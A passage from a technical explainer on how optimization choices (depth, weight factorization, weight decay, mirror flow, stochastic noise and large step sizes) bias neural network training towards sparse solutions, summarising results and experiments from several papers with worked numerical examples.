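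Extra depth thus doesn't make this classifier sparser, even after infinitely long training. The starting weights don't change the set of stationary points, but they can determine which one the network approaches. At N = 2 the penalty is convex, so every stationary point is a minimum, and the starting weights can matter in the limit only when several classifiers share the minimum penalty.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same dependence in simulations of three-layer diagonal networks. On ten random examples with ten inputs, different starting scales led to different local minima. But on four examples where one input carried the signal and nine were noise, runs from large starting weights reached the best solution. They take this as a hint that training may tend to find the best solution when the data have a sparse structure.

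### How long training must run

Moroshko and colleagues also asked how low the loss must be before the limiting penalty describes the classifier. In their networks, each weight in β is a difference of two Nth powers, as in regression, which lets β start at zero. If the starting weights are large, the direction of β first approaches the one with the largest l2 margin. It leaves this kernel regime only when ln(1/loss) becomes comparable to α, the starting scale measured on the effective weights. In simple cases, the classifier then follows the same penalties between l2 and l1 that appear in regression, with α divided by ln(1/loss) replacing the starting scale. Training a classifier for longer therefore has a similar effect to starting a regression from smaller weights.

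For the example (3, 1, 1, 1), we can calculate how far the loss must fall from its starting value of 1 before each of the three unwanted weights of a diagonal network is 1% of the largest weight.

| α | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹²⁹⁶ | 10⁻²⁸⁷ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Moroshko and colleagues report similar extremes on a data set of three examples. A two-layer network with starting weights of 1 had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to get close to the l1 solution. With starting weights of 100, it had to reach about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ just to leave the kernel regime. They could simulate this only by dividing each gradient by the loss, which keeps the steps from becoming vanishingly small. With ordinary gradient flow, the loss falls only slightly faster than 1/t, so even reaching the 10⁻¹³ in the table would take tens of billions of units of time.

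Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two examples for two million steps, until the loss was about 10⁻⁵. The final direction still depended noticeably on the initial weights, although in theory it shouldn't. Similarly, in the finite classification runs of Gissin and colleagues, smaller initial weights gave sparser results.

With small starting weights and extra depth, ordinary training can get close to a sparse classifier, as the lower rows of the table show. But in this example the l1 norm and every penalty with p = 2/N favour the same classifier, so getting close to it doesn't show that the exponent 2/N is responsible. Smaller starting weights also lengthen the initial plateau, so progress that looks fast when measured against the loss can still take many steps.

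### Changing the optimizer instead of the architecture

The bias also depends on how the optimizer turns gradients into steps. The general theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all stored weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Linear networks and ReLU networks without bias terms are examples. For plain gradient descent, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) links the limiting direction to minimizing the l2 norm of the stored weights under margin constraints. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the result to steepest descent in other norms. Steepest descent in the l1 norm is coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time.

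*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies mirror flow. In its main examples, mirror flow multiplies the gradient of each stored weight θ by a factor that depends on the weight's current size. If the factor is √(θ² + λ), large weights move faster than small ones. The effective weights of a two-layer diagonal network follow this rule, which comes from the hyperbolic entropy. Using it on an ordinary network is much like splitting every stored weight into two factors. Another choice, based on the pth power of the weights, slows large weights when p is above 2.

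The stored weights tend in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the l1 norm with the hyperbolic entropy, or the lp norm with the pth-power rule. In a two-layer ReLU network, this affects how many neurons stay active. A neuron's strength is defined here as the size of its output weight times the norm of its incoming weights, using the norm that matches the optimizer. The penalty is the sum of the strengths, each raised to the power ½ for the hyperbolic entropy, 1 for gradient descent and 3/2 for p = 3. Replacing one neuron of strength 2 with two of strength 1 raises the first penalty from 1.41 to 2, leaves the second at 2 and lowers the third from 2.83 to 2. The penalty therefore favours few active neurons with the hyperbolic entropy and many with p = 3.

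Jacobs and Montúfar tested this on 200 points labelled by a network with three neurons. They trained networks with 100 neurons until the loss was below 10⁻⁵⁰, increasing the step size as the loss fell. With the hyperbolic entropy, training concentrated the weight on a few neurons pointing in the same directions as the original three. With p = 3, the network also learned those directions but kept using all its active neurons, and gradient descent gave more diffuse weights. The neurons moved far from their random starts in all three cases, so learning useful features doesn't by itself imply sparsity.

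The constant λ does not affect the limiting penalty, but it greatly affects the time needed to approach it. For the hyperbolic entropy, the time bound grows like exp((√λ · n)^L), where n is the number of stored weights and L is the power in the definition of a homogeneous network. For a two-layer network with 300 weights and λ = 0.1, the bound is e⁹⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constants. Jacobs and Montúfar recommend a λ of about 1/n², which removes the exponential dependence on n. In their experiments with p = 3 and a large λ, training ten times longer barely changed the learned features, which still resembled those from gradient descent.

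They also trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting in the kernel regime. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy and pushed more first-layer weights close to zero. Pruning could remove more weights from this network before accuracy fell than from one trained by gradient descent. It could remove fewer from a network trained with p = 10. The weight distribution in the last layer stayed the same. All the runs used the same architecture, so the difference in prunability came from the optimizer, not from depth.

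## Weight decay on weights split into several factors

Weight decay makes a diagonal network with more than two layers prefer sparsity more strongly than the l1 norm does, an effect that the extra layers don't have in regression without a penalty. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding the sum of the squared stored weights to the loss. If each product combines N stored weights, this sum acts on the products as an lp penalty with p = 2/N. Classification produces the same exponent without any penalty.

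In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) use this to make ordinary image networks sparse. They replace every weight and bias with a product of N trainable factors, train the factors by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and multiply them together after training. The resulting network has the same architecture as the original and can represent the same functions. N is now the number of factors in each weight, so an 18-layer network can have N = 2 or N = 4.

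### The cheapest way to write a product

Suppose N factors ω₁, …, ω_N multiply to w. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the average of N non-negative numbers is at least the Nth root of their product, and that the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. For the squares of the factors, this gives

(ω₁² + … + ω_N²)/N ≥ (ω₁² · … · ω_N²)^(1/N) = |w|^(2/N).

The smallest possible sum of squares is therefore N|w|^(2/N), which is reached only when the factors are balanced, meaning that they all have magnitude |w|^(1/N). For example, the weight 0.25 has a sum of squares of 0.5 when written as 0.5 × 0.5, but about 1.06 when written as 1 × 0.25.

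The table compares the cost of one weight of 1 with that of two weights of 0.5, assuming balanced factors.

| N | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 |

Ordinary weight decay (N = 1) penalises one large weight more than two smaller ones with the same total magnitude. With two factors, the penalties are equal, as under the l1 norm. With three or more factors, the single large weight has the lower penalty.

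Kolb and colleagues multiply the sum of squares by λ/N, where λ sets the strength of the decay, so the penalty is λ|w|^(2/N) when the factors are balanced and larger when they are not. They prove that the loss with decay on the factors has the same global and local minima as the loss with the lp penalty on the weights. Splitting the weights therefore adds no bad minima, but it doesn't remove those caused by the lp penalty, which is non-convex when N is above 2.

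Peter Hoff split each coefficient into two factors to solve the lasso in 2017, and Liu Ziyin and Zihao Wang applied this method to neural networks in 2023. Kolb and colleagues extended it to more than two factors.

### What changes when there is a penalty

In the example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the bias without a penalty leaves the second weight of a two-layer diagonal network near its starting value. Adding weight decay of 0.2 times the sum of squares of the four stored weights moves the minimum to the earlier lasso solution (0.9, 0), because this penalty equals 0.4 times the l1 norm when the factors are balanced. Near that solution, the remaining error pushes the second weight's factors up with a strength of 0.2, while decay pulls them down with a strength of 0.4, so they shrink exponentially towards zero.

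Decay also makes two factors u and v approach equal magnitude, whatever their starting values, because the difference u² − v², which stays constant without decay, shrinks exponentially.

At N = 3 or more, the penalty can favour a different solution from the one that training reaches without it. For the earlier pair of examples with inputs (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), training from small, equal weights without decay leads to (1, 1, 0), but with weak decay on three factors, the one-input fit (0, 0, 2.5) has a lower penalty. There is still a local minimum near (1, 1, 0), and training from small, equal factors would still end there, because the first two weights grow first and remove most of the error that could have made the third grow.

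### Why zero is hard to leave

Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factors, so a weight whose factors are all zero has a zero gradient on every batch, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent can't move it. Kolb and colleagues prove that such a weight stays at zero for the rest of training, and that balanced factors stay balanced. A weight with factors 0 and 0.5 can still recover, because the first factor's gradient is multiplied by 0.5, but decay shrinks the second factor and makes recovery gradually harder.

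With three or more factors, a weight can also be lost before it reaches zero. Let m be the common size of its factors and g the strength with which the data push the weight up. Under gradient flow, each factor changes at the rate

g · m^(N−1) − (2λ/N) · m.

At N = 2, the factors grow whenever g is larger than λ, however small they are. At N = 3 or more, they grow only if m^(N−2) is larger than 2λ/(Ng). With g = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the weight has to be above about 0.0003 at N = 3 and 0.0025 at N = 4. Weights below these thresholds shrink to zero, even if the data support a large weight. Tiny starting weights strengthen the preference for sparsity when there is no penalty, but with a penalty they can cause useful weights to be lost.

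Standard initialization makes this worse. In a layer with 100 inputs, it typically draws weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each weight is instead the product of four factors drawn this way, its standard deviation is only 0.0001, and the signal becomes about 1,000 times weaker at each layer. Kolb and colleagues found that standard initialization consistently failed for more than two factors and worked in only a few cases with two.

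Drawing the factors with a larger standard deviation, about 0.56 in this example, brings the product's standard deviation back to 0.1. But a product of four normally distributed numbers is usually very close to zero and occasionally very large. Its kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution depends on extreme values, is 81, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Many weights would start so close to zero that they hardly move, and in a test with ten factors this reduced accuracy even without weight decay. Kolb and colleagues therefore redraw any factor whose magnitude falls outside a chosen range. Engineers often start biases at zero, but a factorized bias could never leave zero, so they start the biases at other values.

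### Compression and accuracy

An engineer could also add the l1 norm to the loss directly. The slope of this penalty jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so stochastic gradient descent tends to step back and forth across zero instead of settling there. Kolb and colleagues compared the direct penalty with weight decay on factored weights, using Fashion-MNIST clothing images and LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. At 80% test accuracy, the two-factor version kept about one weight in 350, and three factors gave up to four times fewer weights at the same accuracy. Even after pruning, the network trained with the direct penalty needed twice as many weights as the two-factor version to reach 80%. The direct penalty and the two-factor version have the same minima, so this difference must come from how training moves towards them.

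The main comparison covers five network and data set pairs. The table gives the compression ratio (the original number of weights divided by the number left) of the sparsest network within five percentage points of the original accuracy. The last column gives the best ratio from three pruning methods. One removes the smallest weights after training, and the other two (SNIP and SynFlow) choose which weights to remove before training.

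| Network and data | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | Best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 52 | 75 | 75 | 22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

A compression ratio of 506 leaves LeNet-300-100 with roughly 530 of its 266,000 weights. In the first four rows, the best factorized network is about 3 to 10 times as compressed as the best pruned one. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of a large photo collection, the advantage is only about 12%. Part of the gap at high compression exists because two of the pruning methods remove entire layers and cut the network in two, while the factorized networks stay connected.

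Adding a third factor usually helps, but adding a fourth helps in some cases and hurts in others. With a tolerance of ten percentage points instead of five, three or four factors give the highest compression in all five rows, though the gain over two factors ranges from 8% to about 300%. With the five-point tolerance, four factors do worse than two on all three larger tasks.

There is little reason to split the weights at moderate sparsity. LeNet-300-100 reaches 98.3% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits before any compression. Removing the smallest 90% of its weights does not change this, while the factorized versions with the same number of weights reach between 97.3% and 97.5%. At 99.75% sparsity, three factors give 93.6% and four give 94.3%, compared with 75% for pruning the smallest weights. Two factors give 10%, which is chance.

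Kolb and colleagues tried up to eight factors with LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, at three learning rates (step sizes). Using more than four improved neither accuracy nor sparsity, and training became increasingly unstable. They had chosen the learning rates from a range that suited four factors, which may have disadvantaged the deeper versions. But earlier work on lp penalties also found that p = ½, which corresponds to four factors, was roughly the best compromise between sparsity and ease of optimization.

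These comparisons hold the set of expressible functions fixed, so differences between the columns come from the factors and how they train, not from the penalty alone. In one run with four factors and too small a learning rate, LeNet-300-100 didn't become sparse at all, although it predicted as well as a version that lost 99.4% of its weights when trained with a larger learning rate.

During training, the network also tends to learn easy patterns first, then temporarily lose accuracy while weights begin to disappear, and finally recover accuracy as it becomes sparser still. Weights begin to disappear at almost the same time as their factors become balanced. Stronger decay compresses the network more, but the network takes longer to predict well on new data.

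The zeros in these networks are scattered, so they save less computation than removing whole neurons or filters would. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) extends the method to groups of weights. It multiplies each group by N − 1 trainable numbers, called gates, and applies decay to both the group and its gates. By the same inequality, the smallest penalty is proportional to the group's l2 norm raised to the power 2/N, so all the weights in a group become zero together.

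### Products in ordinary ReLU networks

A ReLU network contains products of weights even if nobody splits its weights into factors. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have length 5 and its outgoing weight is 0.2. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias by 5 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 5 leaves the network's output unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. But the sum of the squared weights falls from 25.04 to 2.

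Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, turn this into a general result. Let w be the vector of incoming weights and v the vector of outgoing ones. Over all such rescalings, the sum ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² is smallest when the two lengths are equal, and it is then 2‖w‖‖v‖. For a network with one hidden layer, half the sum of squared weights therefore becomes, at a minimum,

Σ ‖w‖‖v‖,

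with one term for each neuron. This is an l1 penalty on the strengths of the neurons, known as a group lasso, and it can set some of them exactly to zero. Parhi and Nowak trace an early version to 1998 and its rediscovery to 2015.

The penalty favours networks with few active neurons. Within a neuron, it depends on the ordinary length of w, which doesn't favour zeros, so the surviving neurons can remain dense. In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, so the terms for different neurons overlap. The penalty for every hidden layer still contains unsquared lengths. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) extends the equivalence to networks with several outputs.

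The exponent depends on the penalties applied to a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) shows that a penalty with power p on the outgoing weights and power q on the incoming ones acts on each neuron's strength with the exponent 1/(1/p + 1/q). This exponent is 1 when both powers are 2, and ½ when both are 1, the same as with squared penalties on four factors.

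The argument applies only to activation functions that scale with their input, such as the ReLU, and not to tanh. It describes the minima of the penalized loss but doesn't show whether training reaches them. In *On the Sparsity of Deep Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Regime*, Parhi, Wolf and Nowak report experiments in which weight decay led to sparse and low-rank networks, as the theory predicts. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *PathProx* that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions.

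Yang and colleagues propose an algorithm that works directly with the products ‖w‖‖v‖. After each gradient step on the loss, it shortens each neuron's outgoing weights by a fixed amount and sets them to zero if they are already shorter than that amount. In their experiments it reduced the objective faster than ordinary weight decay and produced sparser networks. The same approach works for the channels of a convolutional network, although filters can also switch off under ordinary weight decay.

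### When dense and sparse fits cost the same

An l1 penalty over neurons is often the same for fits that use different numbers of neurons. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the output is a line with kinks, and each neuron adds one kink. If weight decay is not applied to the biases, the penalty is the total change of slope. For example, a network can fit the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) with a single kink at 1.5, where the slope rises from 0 to 1, or with kinks at 1 and 2 that each raise it by 0.5. The total change is 1 in both cases, as it would be for a suitable fit with a hundred tiny kinks between 1 and 2.

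Including the biases in the decay breaks this tie, as Boursier and Flammarion (2023) show in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. A neuron with incoming weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w. Its incoming length is now √(w² + b²) = |w| · √(1 + x²), so the penalty on each change of slope is multiplied by √(1 + x²). In the example, the penalty is 1.803 for the single kink and 1.825 for the pair. Because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, splitting a kink into two on either side of it always increases the penalty. The increase in this example is only about 1%, so the penalty favours the sparser fit only weakly.

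Boursier and Flammarion prove that the exact fit with the smallest penalty is then unique. It also has the fewest possible kinks, provided that the data never bend in the same direction over six or more consecutive points. Data from a parabola can break this condition, and the paper includes a counterexample in which the fit with the smallest penalty isn't the sparsest. Classification with one input variable needs no such condition. The theorems assume that the network has an unpenalised straight-line term, but the experiments suggest that this matters little.

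Boursier and Flammarion trained a network with 200 hidden neurons, with and without weight decay on the biases. The final function had two kinks with the decay, the fewest that could fit the data, and more scattered kinks without it. Many neurons can stay active in the sparse solution because they line up at the same few kinks, so together they compute a function that a much smaller network could represent. Counting non-zero weights would therefore not reveal the sparsity. With small starting weights, both versions gave sparse functions. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the implicit bias of training, since gradient descent treats biases like any other weight. They say it is unclear whether the sparsity improves predictions on new data.

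A penalty with p below 1 breaks the tie more strongly in favour of the single kink. At p = ½, the penalty is 1 for the single kink and 1.41 for the pair. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, study this penalty for networks with one hidden layer. With one input, any p below 1 gives a minimum-penalty fit that needs at most N − 2 neurons for N data points and has the smallest total change of slope. Below some threshold for p, it also has the fewest possible kinks.

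The threshold result extends to any number of inputs, where the fit with the smallest penalty has the fewest non-zero incoming weights and biases among its active neurons. Unlike the theorem on biases, it holds for every data set. But the threshold depends on the data, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it. The theorem also describes the global minimum of a non-convex problem, and gradient training may not reach that minimum. In small experiments on artificial data, training with p = 0.4 found the sparsest fit for one input and gave much sparser networks than weight decay.

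Splitting weights into factors is one way to obtain such a penalty. In a one-input network, a neuron's change of slope is already a product of two weights. Splitting each weight into two factors and applying decay to all four factors, but not to the biases, gives p = ½ by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Whether this is below the threshold depends on the data.

### Keeping one weight and changing the step

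A weight made of two balanced factors can't change sign, because it would have to pass through zero, where it gets stuck. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping a single weight and imitating the factors in the optimizer. After each ordinary step, the method multiplies the weight by an exponential that depends on its sign and gradient. In the limit of small steps, a weight θ then moves at 1 + α|θ| times its usual speed, where α is a setting. With the paper's value of α = 200, a weight of 1 moves 201 times as fast as usual and a weight of 0.001 moves 1.2 times as fast. Large weights still move faster, but a weight near zero keeps roughly its usual speed, so it can cross zero.

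For linear regression from a zero start, the method's implicit bias lies between l2 and l1 and approaches l1 as α grows. Jacobs and colleagues consider it less suited to producing sparsity by itself and recommend combining it with pruning. They tested it with AC/DC, which alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest. Adding the method raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, from 72.6% to 75.5% with 95% of its weights removed. The test also used extra explicit decay, so the gain can't be attributed to the implicit bias alone.

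Transformers need a further change because engineers usually train them with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that all weights take steps of similar size. This tends to even out the weights. Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026), in *HORST*, therefore use Adam's rescaled step instead of the raw gradient in the exponential. When AC/DC removed 90% of the weights from DeiT-base, an image transformer, ImageNet accuracy was 68.9% with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 76.8% with HORST. They switched off HORST's own extra decay for this test, so the multiplicative step is the more likely cause of the gain. Their proof of an l1 bias covers related optimizers but not yet the limiting case that most resembles Adam.

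## Training with noisy gradients and large steps

Most theorems about diagonal networks assume gradient flow on the whole data set, but engineers usually take large steps and compute each gradient from a few examples. Both changes affect which solution a two-layer diagonal network reaches, and both effects follow from the same calculation.

### What one finite step changes

Take one input with effective weight uv, and let z be the step size multiplied by g, the correlation between the input and the remaining error. A step of gradient descent replaces u by u + zv and v by v + zu. It therefore multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + z and the difference u − v by 1 − z, which gives

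new (u² − v²) = (1 − z²) · old (u² − v²).

Gradient flow keeps u² − v² fixed at 4α, where α is the starting scale that determines how close the solution comes to the smallest l1 norm. With finite steps, u² − v² no longer stays fixed. As long as z stays between −1 and 1, every step shrinks it, and training continues as if it had started from a smaller α.

For example, let u = 0.2 and v = 0, so that α = 0.01. A step with z = 0.5 leaves u at 0.2 and moves v to 0.1. This reduces u² − v² from 0.04 to 0.03 and the effective starting scale from 0.01 to 0.0075. Ten steps with z = 0.05 push the weight by the same total amount but lower the scale by only 2.5%.

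Suppose the next step has z = −0.5. This returns v to zero, so the effective weight is zero again, but u falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The two pushes cancel, but their squares add up, so the effective starting scale drops to about 0.0056.

### Noise acts like a smaller start

In stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, z is the step size times the input's value times the error on that example. Its sign varies from one example to the next, so many of the pushes cancel while their squares accumulate. If h is the average squared value of the input and γ is the step size, z² averages about γ²h times the mean squared error. Over a whole run, the effective starting scale becomes

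α · exp(−γ · h · E),

where E is the area under the curve of mean squared error against training time (the number of steps times the step size).

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proves this formula for a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent. For small enough step sizes, the model fits the data exactly with high probability, and the solution minimizes the same hyperbolic entropy as under gradient flow, but with the smaller scale. If γhE is 2, the scale falls to 14% of its original value. A loss that falls more slowly has a larger area under its curve, so slower training gives a sparser solution.

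They tested the formula on a problem with 40 examples, 100 inputs and five non-zero true weights. Stochastic gradient descent recovered the true weights better than full-batch gradient descent with the same step size. They then computed the effective starting weights from the stochastic run and used them to start a full-batch run, which ended at approximately the same solution. So in this model, full-batch gradient descent could get the same benefit from smaller starting weights. Minibatch steps still take less computation, because each uses only one of the 40 examples.

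The noise has this effect because it scales with the weights. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so when both are near zero, the noise in both is small too. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value, however small that value is. Repeated noise therefore shrinks an irrelevant input's factors exponentially, and because the noise shrinks with them, it can't push them away from zero again. A relevant input has a consistent gradient that restores its weight. Noise of a fixed size would keep moving small weights away from zero, and Pesme and colleagues point out that their result would fail for noise of equal strength in every direction.

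Noise helps shrink small weights in a two-layer network, which gradient flow alone hardly does. But minibatch noise fades as the errors on individual examples go to zero. Label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the label at every step, keeps the noise going. Pesme and colleagues used it for the first 1,000 steps of a run. Training became much slower and still hadn't converged after a million steps, but the weights were much closer to the true ones than without label noise. Too much label noise can prevent convergence.

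### Large steps on the whole data set

Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, but large steps still shrink u² − v². *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) calls the accumulated effect the Gain. For each input, the Gain is the sum of −ln|1 − z²| over all steps, so one step with z = 0.5 adds 0.29. The effective starting scale is α · exp(−Gain), so a larger Gain, despite the name, means a smaller effective starting scale.

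When the initial weights are tiny, the penalty per unit of weight is about ln(1/α), and the Gain raises it to ln(1/α) + Gain. If all inputs have the same large Gain, the penalty comes closer to a plain l1 norm. If the Gains differ, it becomes a weighted l1 norm that penalizes the inputs with the largest Gain most. Smaller initial weights make a two-layer network sparser only if they are reduced equally for all inputs.

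In full-batch training on a sparse problem, the relevant inputs accumulate the most Gain, so training penalizes the inputs the network should use. With random inputs and plenty of examples, the first gradient for each input is close to its true weight, so the relevant inputs receive large updates and the irrelevant ones receive almost none.

Squared gradients are much more even across inputs when computed from single examples than from the full batch. Suppose three inputs have a true weight of 1, the rest have a true weight of 0, and all input values are independent standard normal numbers. At the start, the squared single-example gradient averages 5 for a relevant input and 3 for an irrelevant one. The squared full-batch gradient is close to 1 and 0, respectively.

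Even and colleagues trained networks with stochastic and full-batch gradient descent on 20 examples, each with 30 inputs, of which three were relevant. With small steps, both methods matched gradient flow. With larger steps, the stochastic method recovered the true weights better and the full-batch method recovered them worse. In 100 further runs with different random inputs, the Gain was similar across inputs for the stochastic method but concentrated on the relevant ones for the full-batch method.

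Starting with a smaller α doesn't solve the full-batch problem, because the error stays large for longer and the Gain grows in proportion to ln(1/α), as the ordinary penalty does. With independent inputs, a true weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, a rough calculation puts the extra penalty on a relevant input at about 5% for any α.

Even and colleagues prove that their description holds for any sequence of step sizes, provided training converges to an exact fit. They prove convergence only for fairly small steps. Their explanation of the uneven Gain also relies on the experimental observation that the first few steps largely determine how the Gain is spread over the inputs.

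### The edge of stability

The curvature of the loss limits how large a step can be. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step of size γ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − γc. If γc is above 2, the distance grows, and the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, is below 2/γ.

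A diagonal network initialised near zero starts in a flat region, and the sharpness rises as its weights grow. When the sharpness reaches 2/γ, training may oscillate for a long time instead of diverging. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives an example with three inputs and two training examples. The training examples are (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with target 3.1. The weights (0, 0, 3.1) fit the data using one input, and (2.19, 2.19, 0) fit it using two. The one-input fit has the smaller l1 norm, but its sharpness is at least 6.2, while the two-input fit can have a sharpness as low as 4.4.

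With a step size of 0.3, the limit 2/γ is 6.67, so training can settle at the one-input fit. With a step size of 0.4, the limit falls to 5. On the line between the one-input and two-input fits, only points at least two thirds of the way to the two-input fit, such as (1.45, 1.45, 1.05), are then flat enough. Sanyal and colleagues trained with each step size for 500 steps. The smaller step gave a solution close to the one-input fit, while training with the larger step oscillated and put more weight on the other two inputs.

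Even and colleagues describe the same process in a larger problem with 50 examples and 100 inputs, two of them relevant. Full-batch training first follows gradient flow towards the sparse fit, then oscillates because that fit is too sharp for the step size. Only the relevant weights oscillate noticeably, since the factors of the other weights are near zero. The oscillations add Gain to the relevant inputs and gradually move their weights towards zero, until training reaches a flatter fit and converges. With stochastic gradients, the fluctuations spread over all the inputs.

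### Drift

The Gain describes only part of what finite steps do. Gradient flow would multiply u + v by e^z and u − v by e^(−z), but a finite step multiplies them by 1 + z and 1 − z. For z = 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1.65 and 0.61. The Gain measures the combined error in the two quantities. It doesn't depend on the sign of z, so it penalizes positive and negative weights equally.

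Sanyal and colleagues study the difference between the two errors, which they call Drift. In absolute value, one step contributes

ln((1 + |z|)/(1 − |z|)) − 2|z|.

Drift lowers the penalty on weights that grow in the direction of the push and raises it on weights of the opposite sign. Even and colleagues included this effect in their theorem as a tiny shift in the starting point and treated it as negligible, but the penalty is so steep near zero that a tiny shift can correspond to a substantial change in slope.

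For small z, Gain grows as z² and Drift as about ⅔z³, so Drift matters mostly when steps are large. In the three-input example with a step size of 0.3, z at the first step is 0.93 for the third input and 0.66 for the other two. The table shows how much this first step adds to the penalty on each fit, per unit of target.

| | One-input fit | Two-input fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | +2.00 | +0.80 |
| Drift | −1.46 | −0.37 |
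| Total | +0.54 | +0.43 |

Gain alone would shift the preference towards the two-input fit by 1.20, but Drift cancels about 90% of that shift. If z were 0.1 for the third input, Drift would cancel only about 11%.

Drift builds up early in training, while the gradients are large and each keeps its sign from step to step. At the edge of stability, successive gradients roughly alternate in sign, so their contributions to Drift cancel, but the Gain keeps growing. For example, a step with z = 0.5 followed by one with z = −0.5 adds 0.58 to the Gain and nothing to Drift. This is why the run with step size 0.4 loses its protection. Sanyal and colleagues prove that Drift builds up early and that the later contributions cancel, under assumptions about the signs and sizes of the gradients.

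Drift therefore restores sparsity, relative to the Gain alone, when it builds up mainly on the relevant inputs and training settles before long oscillations begin. In this example, the Gain and Drift together never favour the one-input fit more than gradient flow does, as long as z stays above −1. In a larger experiment by Sanyal and colleagues with full-batch steps, the gradient-flow penalty, without Gain or Drift, also gave the sparsest solution. The two effects can reverse when z is very large. With targets of 16 and a step size of 0.1, the Gain favours the one-input fit and Drift favours the two-input fit until the error has fallen.

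### Moving the Gain to the irrelevant inputs

Sanyal and colleagues also change the update so that inputs with small gradients accumulate the most Gain. Their method, Gain Control, multiplies each factor by 1 + z² before adding the usual gradient term, then divides all the factors by a common number that depends on the largest z. If the largest z is 0.5, the method divides both factors of an input with no gradient by about 1.15 and gives the input with the largest gradient no extra increase. It doesn't require identifying the relevant inputs. In effect, it applies temporary weight decay to inputs whose gradients from the current error are small.

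They tested Gain Control on 48 examples with 768 inputs each, four of which were relevant. The step size was 0.35 for the first 500 passes through the data and 0.05 for the rest of the 10,000. All the runs reached the edge of stability. Gain Control ended much closer to the true weights than either full-batch gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent with batches of 12. It also did better with a constant step size of 0.1, though it converged more slowly.

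Stochastic gradient descent failed to recover the weights accurately here, although Even and colleagues found that large steps helped it. Large steps evidently don't guarantee recovery. The new problem has far fewer examples per input, and each batch contains a quarter of the data, so the gradients are less noisy.

In an exploratory test, Sanyal and colleagues trained an image transformer, DeiT-Small, on ImageNet. They defined versions of Gain and Drift for the singular values of the matrix products that control attention. Sparsity in these values means low rank. Drift levelled off early while Gain kept growing, and across three training configurations, the runs with more Drift ended with lower effective rank. The theory assumes that the optimizer updates each coordinate separately, but they used Muon, which doesn't. They treat the result as only suggestive.

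### Large steps in image networks

Engineers often train image networks with a large constant step size and reduce it later. During the first phase, the training loss can stop improving for a long time, but a longer first phase still gives better predictions after the reduction. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that gradient noise makes the network sparser during this plateau.

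Their simplest example has a single effective weight θ². If the input and target are both 1 and the step size is 1.1, θ ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12 instead of settling at 1. They prove that this bouncing can also persist when the examples are random. Stochastic gradient descent on a squared error is mathematically the same as full-batch gradient descent with a particular kind of label noise. The variance of this noise is proportional to the loss, so the noise stops fading if the loss stops falling.

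In 2022, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues analysed two-layer diagonal networks trained with constant label noise on a sparse problem. The irrelevant weights shrink to zero exponentially fast, while the relevant ones fluctuate near their true values. Reducing the step size afterwards removes the fluctuations and recovers the sparse solution.

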